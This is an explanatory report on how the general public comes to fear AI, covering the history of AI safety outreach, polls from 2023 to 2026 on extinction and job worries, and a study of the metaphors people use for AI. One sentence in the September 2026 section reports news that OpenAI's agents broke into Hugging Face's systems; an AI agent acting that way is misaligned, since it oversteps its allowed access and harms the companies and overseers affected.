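# How the general public comes to see AI as dangerous, and what AI safety outreach has learned

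## The public, the specialists and how opinion is measured

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from job losses to human extinction. For about twenty years, a small number of people debated the most extreme of these risks, mostly with one another. They were AI researchers, members of the rationalist community (writers and readers around the internet forum LessWrong) and effective altruists, whose movement tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Their central argument is that AI systems may become more capable than people and may not share people's goals. If both things happen, people may be unable to stop them from doing enormous harm.

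*The AI safety movement needs normies*, an essay in the AI news outlet Transformer, reported that by spring 2026 a majority of Americans felt uncomfortable about where AI was heading. This doesn't show that most Americans had absorbed the specialists' argument, since a film, a layoff or a dislike of billionaires can make someone uneasy about AI even if they have never encountered the idea that a machine might pursue goals of its own. This report is about how a lay audience comes to see AI as dangerous. "Lay" here means having no technical training in AI and no tie to the communities that first argued about its dangers, and implies nothing about intelligence.

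Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a looser term for AI that can do most of what a human mind can do. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. It need not be fatal. A company that could not shut down its own software for a weekend would have suffered a small loss of control. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends humanity's control over its future, so it includes a loss of control only if it cannot be reversed. Present harms are harms people already see or expect soon, such as job loss, damage to children, deepfakes (faked images or recordings of real people) and the local effects of data centres.

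A frame is the familiar story or comparison a person uses to make sense of a new issue. Two people can read the same report of a misbehaving AI system and want different things done because one thinks of a killer robot and the other of a careless employer. Salience is how high people rank an issue among everything else they care about. It can be low even when people are very worried. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) guessed that most people might not need convincing that there was a problem, though they did not seem to think it the most pressing one.

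### Why specialists kept away from the public

Transformer claims that AI safety work "excluded the public by design". *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?*, a guide for would-be communicators, mentions two possible reasons for this, the fear of giving people a bad first impression of the subject and the fear of attracting "badly aimed mass attention".

Many specialists also feared starting a race to build AI. The case for danger is that AI could be immensely powerful and that it could turn on whoever builds it. The first point is much easier to grasp, and a listener who takes in only that point may conclude that his own country or company should build AI first. According to Transformer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* brought the worry about extinction to a wide readership and also helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI, the company that later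 made ChatGPT. But this example concerns readers with the money and skill to build AI, so it is weak evidence of how a bus driver or a nurse would respond to the same book.

The specialists also worried about ridicule, above all from AI researchers, whose goodwill they wanted. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, who expected a push for regulation to fail and leave those researchers thinking of safety advocates as "morons, weirdos, Luddites". She thought he had misread the researchers. The median respondent in a survey of machine-learning researchers put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10 per cent, so a call for caution was hardly an attack on them.

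As for badly aimed attention, the thought was that an alarmed public would demand useless measures and crowd out useful ones. Grace answered that obstruction needs little understanding. People who disliked genetic engineering slowed it down without knowing how it worked. Her answer serves a campaign whose aim is delay. It offers much less to someone who wants one particular technical rule and fears getting a different one. Others had a darker picture in mind. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), a LessWrong discussion, one participant imagined 30 million Americans deciding that AI mattered more than anything else, and reckoned that over 30,000 of them would be too unpredictable for comfort. ("Alignment" is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.)

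These fears rested on a belief that only an intellectual elite could follow the argument, so if professors on Twitter would not accept it, the masses never would. But Grace could not remember ever having trouble discussing the danger with strangers, including many Uber drivers. A make-up artist in a shop ranted to her about it at length. She suspected that the sceptics who would not budge were mostly in intellectual circles close to the specialists, among people with a reputation at stake in the dispute. She also guessed that many people assume somebody programmed modern AI line by line, and would worry more if they learned that its makers do not understand its inner workings either.

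Grace presents these as anecdotes, and a driver has reasons to agree with a passenger. But the belief she was disputing seems to have rested on no better evidence, since the people who held it had mostly argued with one another and with hostile experts.

A shortage of people was another cause, according to several participants in the LessWrong discussion. One had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, where an early project to test ways of talking about extinction risks "went nowhere" because it lacked staff. Others recalled that in the early 2000s people expected a lone programmer to build the decisive AI in a basement, after which events would move too fast for politics to respond. In that scenario, public opinion would hardly matter, because there would be no company to regulate and no time to regulate it.

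### The turn of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months the picture of AI being built in a basement looked wrong. A few large companies were building the most capable systems publicly, and anyone with a browser could try one. In March 2023 an open letter called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

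Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI since the early 2000s and whose writing did much to form the rationalist community, refused to sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with governments willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. He also said he was speaking to outsiders because friends had told him that people outside the industry, when they first heard of the danger, tended to reply "maybe we should not build AGI, then". He found this reaction saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of arguing with insiders.

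That report is second-hand, and Yudkowsky does not say how many people it covers. In a debate over Yudkowsky's TIME article on the Effective Altruism Forum, one member reported sending it to four friends with no connection to AI or effective altruism. One friend could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but deferred to the experts who thought it possible, and favoured slowing down drastically. Another found it intuitive that something powerful, poorly understood and fast-moving was dangerous, but thought the article was overwrought and its argument had missing links. Both accepted caution without fully accepting, or perhaps following, the reasoning. Another forum member still objected to showing the article to anyone outside the community, and was told that TIME's print edition alone had 1.6 million readers.

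The clearest change came at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. MIRI is a safety organisation, meaning a non-profit or campaign group that works to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that it had aimed its earlier outreach at technical people who might do the research, and that it now expected to put policy and communications ahead of research. Its reasons included a warmer public response to the argument than it had expected, and a one-sentence statement on extinction that the heads of leading AI companies had signed in 2023. It noted that Yudkowsky's article had been TIME's most visited page for a week, which shows attention but is weak evidence of belief. Some staff disagreed, including Lisa Thiergart, who wrote in a note to the same document that she preferred technical arguments aimed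 at government advisers and laboratory decision-makers.

By May 2024, MIRI had explained that policymakers were its main audience, but that the public also had to hear the argument because elected policymakers want to please their constituents. Noah Wilson makes a broader case for outreach, arguing that the largest social changes happened because public sentiment shifted and forced institutions to respond. Some specialists still resist the idea of a popular movement. The commentator Anton Leicht, for example, told Transformer in 2026 that he doubted whether non-experts have enough background to contribute productively.

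### Where the worry might come from

MIRI's surprise raises the question of why so many people accepted something like the argument so quickly if it was as hard as specialists had supposed.

Specialists may have persuaded the public without noticing. A participant in the 2023 LessWrong discussion said that existential risk had become a semi-respectable concern "obviously" because of twenty years of groundwork. On this account, worry spreads from researchers to journalists to readers, and lay people hold it largely on trust. The friend who deferred to the experts is an example. If the account is right, worry should rise after prominent experts speak, and worried people should be able to say who they heard it from.

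Expert warnings don't explain the case of Grace's make-up artist well, since few prominent experts had spoken by December 2022. Another participant in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* proposed that the worry had been there all along, because ordinary people had seen *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* and thought "don't build this" was close to a truism. But the films are decades old, and the same discussion quotes the novelist Bruce Sterling's remark that a thousand such stories had "scarcely slowed anybody down". Fiction might explain why the idea was familiar, but not why people began to treat it as news.

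In the remaining account, fear of uncontrollable machines grows out of anger at the unaccountable companies that own them. People meet AI as a threat to their work, as a thing their children use in private, or as a building going up behind the school, and they conclude that rich men are changing their lives without asking. John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs a campaign group, described to Transformer a "visceral sense of unfairness". A British survey that Grace cites lends this account some support. Respondents felt they had no control over AI's development, and one reason they gave was the power of corporations and government. But the survey was done before ChatGPT was widely used, which suggests that people can distrust AI before they have much experience of it, and this counts against the part of the account that traces distrust to such experience.

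Sherman's own history shows how hard the accounts are to separate. He thinks the public's worry about AI begins with unfairness, but his own began when he came across Yudkowsky's article in TIME.

Which of the three explanations is right matters to anyone planning a campaign. If worry comes from experts, a campaign needs more experts. If fiction has already planted the worry, a campaign mainly has to persuade people that the danger is real and near. If the worry grows out of distrust, a messenger (the person or group that delivers a warning) from an AI company may do harm. All three explanations may be partly true, to different degrees for different people.

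### What polls, open questions and message tests can show

Pollsters put a fixed question with fixed answers to a sample that resembles the population. The results can show how many people accept a statement, and whether that share changes when pollsters repeat the same wording later. People who give the same answer may mean different things by it. A translator who fears for her income and a neighbour who fears extinction may both say they are "very concerned about AI". Polls show salience only if respondents have to rank AI against other issues. They are also weak evidence of why opinion changes. If concern rises in the spring of 2023, for example, it is hard to separate the effects of the pause letter, the TIME article and millions of people's first encounters with ChatGPT, because they all fall in the same few months.

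Open-ended questions are the best way to find out how people frame an issue, because people answer in their own words. A list of possible answers that includes "human extinction" has already suggested the idea to them. But someone who answers "Terminator" to an open-ended question may be stating a belief, making a joke, or using the only image everyone knows. Researchers also have to use judgement when they sort the answers into categories. And people may accept that a danger exists without mentioning it, because it wasn't the first that came to mind.

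The other two methods test messages. In a preference test, people read several messages and choose the one they find most compelling. In a persuasion experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, usually with one group reading something irrelevant, and then compare the groups' views. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the messages.

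Asking people which message is most compelling and testing which one changes their views can give different results, as an invented example shows. A campaign has three short texts about AI, one on jobs, one on children and one on loss of control. It shows all three to 1,000 people and asks which is most compelling. Jobs gets 52 per cent, children 33 and loss of control 15. The campaign then randomly divides 4,000 other people into four equal groups. One group reads about gardening, and each of the others reads one of the three texts. The campaign then asks everyone whether government should have the power to halt a dangerous AI project.

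| What the group read | Said yes | Difference from the gardening group |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 60% | – |
| Jobs | 61% | 1 point |
| Children | 63% | 3 points |
| Loss of control | 68% | 8 points |

With groups of this size, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about four points, so the texts on jobs and children may have had no effect. Only the text on loss of control, which came last in the preference test, clearly changed minds. Readers chose the jobs text because it put well what they already thought, which also left it no room to change their views. The text on loss of control told them something new, which they liked less but which changed their answers.

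Preference tests are still useful, because people outside the experiment choose what to read, while those in it had to read what they were given. If only 15 in 100 would choose the text on loss of control, its eight-point effect shrinks to little more than one point across the whole public. An experiment that measures opinion a minute after the reading also can't show whether the change lasts a month, survives a reply from the other side, or affects a vote. And if all the texts carry the same byline, the result doesn't show whether the messenger matters.

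People do confuse rankings of concerns with tests of messages. A commenter on *Messages, frames and messengers*, an essay on what AI safety might learn from climate campaigning, cited research by the organisation Seismic in which existential-risk framing did worst in almost every demographic group. The commenter inferred that the loudest voices were using the framing least likely to reach anyone not already convinced. Transformer, however, describes the Seismic finding as a ranking of concerns about AI, with existential risk at the bottom. A low rank suggests that people give existential risk low priority, but it doesn't show whether those who ranked it last had ever heard the argument explained, or what they would think if they had.

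## What opinion polls show from 2023 to 2026

In early April 2023, shortly after the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article in TIME, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 per cent.

YouGov had just asked the same people whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether they supported a pause, and the pause question quoted the letter's fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". These questions could have made them more worried. So between 7 and 11 April YouGov surveyed another 1,000 adult citizens. It dropped the question about intelligence, asked about a pause later, and added the answer that AI could not possibly end the human race. Ten per cent chose that answer, and the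 share who were very or somewhat concerned was again 46 per cent.

The earlier questions had evidently not created the worry, but naming AI may have added to it. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race without giving a cause, only 43 per cent were concerned, though anyone who worries that AI will end humanity has reason to worry that humanity will end. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a collection of American polls from the winter of 2025–26, contains the same oddity. Fifty-six per cent worried that they or a relative would lose a job within a year because of AI, but 52 per cent worried that they or a relative would lose a job at all.

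YouGov also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction, and four of them worried more people than AI did: nuclear weapons and world war (66 per cent each), a pandemic (53 per cent) and climate change (52 per cent).

### The extinction question since 2023

Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, points out that few surveys have asked the same question about AI year after year. YouGov's extinction question is an exception. In the table, the November 2023 figure comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), the late 2024 figure from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and the latest figure from YouGov (2026).

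| Date | Americans questioned | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

After three years of warnings and new products, the total share of people who were concerned was about where it began. Between November 2023 and April 2026, the share who were not at all concerned fell from 23 to 16 per cent, while the share who were not sure rose from 11 to 18. The dip in the total at the end of 2024 is probably too large to be chance, but one reading can't show what caused it.

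This is evidence against the idea that expert warnings steadily spread worry among the public. But YouGov's series began after the pause letter, so it can't show whether the letter raised worry.

### Jobs and daily life

Other worries did grow. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) says the latest survey ran from 22 to 28 June 2026. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 55 per cent in 2026. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 25 to 11 per cent.

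In mid-March 2026, Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 adults by phone. Fifty-five per cent said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025 (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). Quinnipiac also asked whether AI would decrease or increase "the number of job opportunities for people", or make little difference. The share expecting a decrease rose from 56 to 70 per cent in eleven months, and the share expecting an increase fell from 13 to 7 per cent (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

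So the worries that grew in polls up to the spring of 2026 were mostly about work and everyday life. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had likewise found in earlier evidence that concern was rising about particular harms such as job loss and deepfakes, but they saw no strong evidence that it was rising about existential risk.

### How high people rank AI

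Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand regulation of AI. In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues, citing this survey among others, say that about 60 per cent of the public was concerned about loss of control over AI, and that the figure had held steady. Seismic concludes that campaigners should talk about things people already care about, and it has a stake in that conclusion. But pollsters with other aims have also found that AI ranks low among people's concerns.

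Blue Rose Research polled Americans about AI for a report that also tests which campaign videos raise support for the Democratic Party. In early 2026, it found that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance to Americans, although no other issue had risen as much over the previous year. In the same period, 69 per cent of its respondents expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful to people.

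The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

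Those three figures are enough to fill in a table for 1,000 typical voters:

| | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 20 | 250 | 270 |
| Do not think it likely, or are unsure | 40 | 690 | 730 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Of the 270 voters who think extinction from AI is likely, 250 (93 per cent) leave AI out of their top two issues. The other 7 per cent include it, compared with 40 of the 730 voters who do not call extinction likely, or between 5 and 6 per cent. These small numbers are rough because the published percentages are rounded, but expecting AI to wipe out humanity seems to make a voter scarcely more likely to treat it as a leading issue. Most of the people who do rank AI highly apparently have something other than extinction in mind.

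The poll doesn't show that voters "don't care" about AI, because a voter with two choices may pick rent and a sick parent's medical bills and put AI third. Voters also tend to choose issues on which they expect politicians to act, and they may not expect much action on AI. Jain's own explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives, after which opinion can change quickly. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make the issue a higher priority for voters.

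### September to November 2026

The polls of September 2026 showed high levels of concern about AI. They followed a public dispute over the pace of AI and the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Concern about extinction was highest in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, in which 38 per cent of adults were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

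Quinnipiac's total is 73 per cent, against YouGov's 45 per cent in April, but much of the difference may come from the questions. YouGov asked whether AI *will cause the end* of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether it *could potentially threaten* survival, and humanity might survive a threat. Also, 18 per cent of YouGov's respondents said they were not sure, while only about 2 per cent of Quinnipiac's gave no opinion. Excluding the undecided raises YouGov's figure to about 54 per cent. The remaining gap of about 20 points could come from the wording, the events of the summer, or both.

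Answers to questions that pollsters had asked before changed less. In September, 53 per cent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in daily life, compared with 55 per cent in March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent said AI was having a negative impact on society. This was the highest share since March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, but it was only three points higher than in August, a difference equal to the poll's margin of error.

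The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of them thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. In January, Blue Rose had found 57 per cent saying "too fast", but 15 per cent of its respondents were not sure, compared with hardly any of AP-NORC's. Leaving out the unsure raises Blue Rose's figure to 67 per cent, so the two polls don't show a rise.

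There are some signs that concern did rise. YouGov ran the headline *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* in the same period. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so the argument was reaching people who would not have looked for it. Still, these polls are better evidence that concern was widespread in September than that it had risen sharply.

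The polls also show what people wanted done about AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Slowing AI development would be a good thing according to 55 per cent, while 13 per cent called it a bad thing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults in a CBS News/YouGov survey, conducted from 16 to 18 September, wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the country had to develop it faster than China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent chose the option of stopping the development of powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

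By November, pollsters were asking about AI as an election issue. Between 26 October and 3 November, Hart Research polled 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six states that vote early in the presidential contest. Ninety-one per cent said the party's next presidential candidate should have a plan for AI, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's report *美 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야"*. This is weak evidence that AI is a priority for these voters, because few voters would tell a pollster that a candidate doesn't need a plan, whatever the subject.

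### "Concerned" and "likely"

In April 2026, YouGov found that 45 per cent of respondents were concerned about human extinction from AI. Two months later, The Argument found that 27 per cent thought it likely. One reason for the difference is that concern depends on how bad an event would be as well as how likely it is. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5 per cent can sensibly say they are very concerned about it and also that it isn't likely.

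Some people also think a catastrophe likely without worrying about it. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 62 per cent thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42 per cent were concerned about it, presumably because many believers expect the end of the world and do not dread it.

For AI, though, the same poll found almost no gap. Forty-four per cent thought it at least somewhat likely to end humanity, and 46 per cent were concerned. So the choice between "concerned" and "likely" can't explain the whole difference between the polls. One person might use "at least somewhat likely" for a one-in-five chance, and another only for a chance better than even. The Argument's poll also came three years later and covered only registered voters.

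Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk of it, and 26 per cent a moderate risk. A newspaper could truthfully report that 17, 37 or 63 per cent of Americans believed AI might destroy humanity, depending on which answers it counted.

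### Who worries

In YouGov's April 2026 survey, people without degrees tended to be more likely than graduates to say AI's effects on society would be negative. We would expect the opposite if, as some specialists supposed, only an educated elite could follow the argument about AI.

| Group | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| No degree | 25% | 48% |
| College degree | 42% | 40% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 24% | 47% |
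| Family income of $100,000 or more | 44% | 37% |
| Women | 23% | 50% |
| Men | 39% | 40% |
| Aged 18–29 | 30% | 44% |
| Aged 65 and over | 31% | 44% |
| Democrats | 29% | 51% |
| Republicans | 34% | 41% |

The groups are small, some with only two or three hundred people, so gaps of a few points mean little. Graduates and non-graduates differed much more clearly in hope than in fear. Graduates were 17 points more likely to expect good effects and 8 points less likely to expect bad ones. They were also less likely to say they were scared, at 18 per cent compared with 26 per cent of people without degrees. Seismic found a similar pattern in its five countries, where women and people on lower incomes worried more.

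This question covers everything AI might do to society, including to wages, so the answers don't show who fears extinction in particular. In Blue Rose's polls, education made little difference even to general pessimism about AI's future, which stood at 44 per cent among white graduates and 43 per cent among white Americans without a degree. The research group Clearer Thinking found that demographic details explained only 8 per cent of the variation in people's overall concern about AI. Being a woman and being spiritual predicted slightly more concern.

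These surveys recorded people's education, not their intelligence, and whether someone has a degree also depends on age, family money and where they grew up. The results therefore can't show whether more intelligent people worry more about AI, but they are evidence against the belief that people need a university education before they will worry about it.

Familiarity with AI also has mixed effects. In April 2023, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, against 37 per cent of those who never used them. In late 2024, the figure was 49 per cent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, against 36 per cent overall. But fear that AI will damage the political process showed the opposite pattern in an April 2026 survey of 1,221 adults by Chapman University in California. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη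 φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that 55 per cent of people who never used AI were afraid of this, against 46 per cent of those who used it weekly. The type of danger seems to matter, though the first and last surveys are three years apart.

In 2023, 60 per cent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 or over. Part of this gap had little to do with AI. It was about as wide for climate change, asteroids and alien invasion, and younger people were more than twice as likely as older people to think humanity might end within ten years. In 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported that younger people were again more worried than older people in the AP-NORC survey, but CBS News found that opinions did not closely follow age.

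Differences by party have changed most. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, but the gap then closed. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats held this view in June 2025. By September 2026, Democrats were the more concerned party on several measures. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats said AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. In an Economist/YouGov poll conducted from 18 to 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

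The two sides answered some questions similarly. In Politico's poll, 17 per cent of each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and Labow reports that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. President Trump had by then publicly opposed slowing AI down, so a question about speed may partly have measured opinions of him.

### Misuse by people or AI acting alone

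In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of people were more worried about AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33 per cent were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. A CBS News poll that didn't make people choose between the two found the same order. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

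Respondents to the Quinnipiac poll who feared both misuse and losing control of AI had to pick one, so the half who picked misuse did not necessarily dismiss the specialists' fear. Their choice still matters for policy, because a voter who pictures a criminal or a hostile army using AI may want stricter limits on who can use it, which would do little about a system that its own makers cannot control.

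People also worry a good deal about a milder form of lost control. For example, a bank that lets software refuse loans with no one checking has reduced human oversight, though its managers could take the power back. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 57 per cent were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, a worry close to the specialists' subject. Of the 15 possible results listed, only deepfakes made more people very concerned (63 per cent). The share was 45 per cent for the replacement of human jobs and 18 per cent for the end of the human race.

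### Outside the United States

Evidence from other countries is thinner, and the questions are rarely the same. YouGov gave people in several Western countries a list of possible causes of human extinction and let them choose the three most likely. Depending on the country, 9 to 16 per cent chose robots or AI, while 53 to 65 per cent chose nuclear war. The figures for AI are low partly because people could choose only three causes, so someone quite worried about AI might still leave it out. In September 2026, after a week of warnings about AI, YouGov published a summary of British opinion headlined *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

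In a Bulgarian survey, loss of control worried far fewer people than present harms such as job losses. The research centre Trend interviewed 1,002 adults face to face between 12 and 18 October 2026, for the organisers of an AI trade fair. Forty-four per cent named job losses among their biggest worries about AI, and 15 per cent named the loss of human control over important decisions, according to Vesti.bg's *Всеки трети българин ползва изкуствен интелект* (2026).

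In Russia, the pollster Russian Field and the science magazine Naked Science surveyed 1,800 adults online between 3 and 6 November 2026, asking whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18 per cent said definitely justified and 41 per cent said more justified than not. The share calling these fears justified rose with age, from 49 per cent of those under 30 to 68 per cent of those over 60. In American polls on extinction, younger people are the more concerned, so the Russian result is a reason to doubt that fear of AI comes from something common to young people everywhere.

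## What people compare AI to when asked

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans online for "the best metaphor for how AI works", recruiting roughly 1,000 a month between May 2023 and August 2024. Unlike the polls about extinction, their question did not mention danger. People completed the sentence "AI is like … because …" in their own words, after reading that accuracy mattered less than how they were thinking. The researchers disabled pasting and discarded 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's. The final set had about 11,800 valid answers.

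### From 11,800 answers to 20 comparisons

Cheng and colleagues first sorted the answers with software. They deleted "AI" and "artificial intelligence" so that answers would not look alike just because they shared those words. A language model then turned each answer into a list of 768 numbers, with similar meanings giving similar lists. A second program shortened each list to 20 numbers, and a third grouped answers whose lists were close together. The researchers did not set the number of groups in advance, and this program could leave answers ungrouped. It found 50 groups, which held about 80 per cent of the answers.

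The researchers then discussed the 50 groups and merged those that shared an idea, which left 20 headings. For example, they combined a group about stringing ideas together with one about a chef combining ingredients, under the heading "synthesiser". They then measured how similar each leftover answer was to the average answer under each heading, on a scale with a maximum of 1. If an answer scored above 0.6, they put it under the heading it most resembled. About 10 per cent of all answers still had no heading.

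The last column of the table shows which comparisons became clearly more or less common over the period.

| AI is like a … | Share of answers | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | |
| Brain | 10% | |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Library | 5% | Fell |
| Force shaping the future | 5% | |
| Genie | 4% | |
| Mirror | 4% | Fell |
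| Child | 4% | Rose |
| Synthesiser | 3% | Fell |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |
| Life form | 2% | |
| Animal | 2% | |
| Unexplored realm | 2% | |
| God | 1% | Rose |
| Character from folklore | 1% | |
| Thief | 0.5% | |

Only one of the 20 headings, "thief", describes AI outright as a threat. It covers 57 answers, which describe a threat to jobs and creative work. Two other headings could also imply danger, since a life form may grow beyond human control and a force that shapes the future may shape it badly.

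But the headings don't reveal some of the fearful answers, because the software grouped answers by overall meaning and had no category for fear. One person under "force shaping the future" compared AI to a runaway train that might crash into our towns. The folklore heading includes a wolf in sheep's clothing and a golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, which the respondent expected to turn on its creator and destroy him. One person under "god" thought people were "severely underestimating how powerful Godlike intelligence really is" and called AI the biggest threat to our existence apart from the spread of nuclear weapons. Cheng and colleagues did not count such answers, so the share of people who mentioned a danger unprompted is unknown, though it must be above 0.5 per cent.

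The question also made people less likely to mention danger. Someone explaining how a gas boiler works will talk about the flame and the pipes, even if he worries about an explosion. Many of the people who called AI a calculator or a search engine may have shared the concern about extinction that YouGov had found a month before the study began. The comparisons do show that danger is not part of how most people explain what AI is.

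### Human-likeness and warmth

To measure how far people treat AI as human, Cheng and colleagues had a language model fill a gap. If someone wrote "AI is a teacher", the model estimated how likely the words "he", "she" and "it" were to begin the sentence "___ is a teacher". The score is the logarithm of one probability divided by another:

score = log [ P(he or she) / P(it) ]

Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 0.50, "she" 0.20 and "it" 0.05. The ratio is 0.70 / 0.05 = 14, and its natural logarithm is about 2.6. For "AI is a library" the figures might be 0.01, 0.01 and 0.40, which gives a ratio of 0.05 and a score of about −3. Any score above zero counts as human-like. (These probabilities are invented.)

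The share of human-like answers rose by 34 per cent over the study. If it had started at 30 in 100, it would have ended at about 40. But the score depends on which words are normally associated with people, and someone who compares AI to a librarian may mean only that it finds things quickly.

Cheng and colleagues scored warmth and competence in a similar way, by measuring whether each answer was closer in meaning to words like "friendly" or to their opposites. Average warmth rose by 41 per cent and competence fell by 8 per cent. The rise in warmth may be small in absolute terms, because scores run from −1 to 1 and a rise from 0.10 to 0.14 would be 40 per cent. Individual scores can also be plainly wrong. For example, "It grinds my gears" was scored as warm.

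Each month's answers came from different people, so the rise doesn't show that individuals changed their minds. The share of white respondents also fell, from 74 per cent in May 2023 to 61 per cent in April 2024, and people of colour portrayed AI as warmer and more human-like throughout. This change can explain only a little of the rise in human-likeness. Even if the two groups differed by 10 points, a 13-point change in the mix would move the total by just over one point.

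There seems to be no published repeat of the study, so nobody knows whether people's comparisons for AI kept getting friendlier after August 2024. Polls since then have found more people expecting AI to harm daily life. The comparisons could have become friendlier over the same period, because a person can find a chatbot charming and still expect it to put her sister out of work.

### Who trusts AI

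Women and non-binary people gave less warm but more human-like comparisons than men. They named robots and genies more often, while men more often named a teacher, a search engine or a computer. Women and non-binary people also trusted AI less, which fits the polls in which women were more worried. People of colour were more likely than white respondents to mention genies and gods, and they trusted AI more.

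People the study classed as older, meaning 38 and over, also trusted AI more and were more likely to call it a friend. Fewer than 3 per cent of the May 2023 sample were 65 or over, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that the sample represented the country by age.

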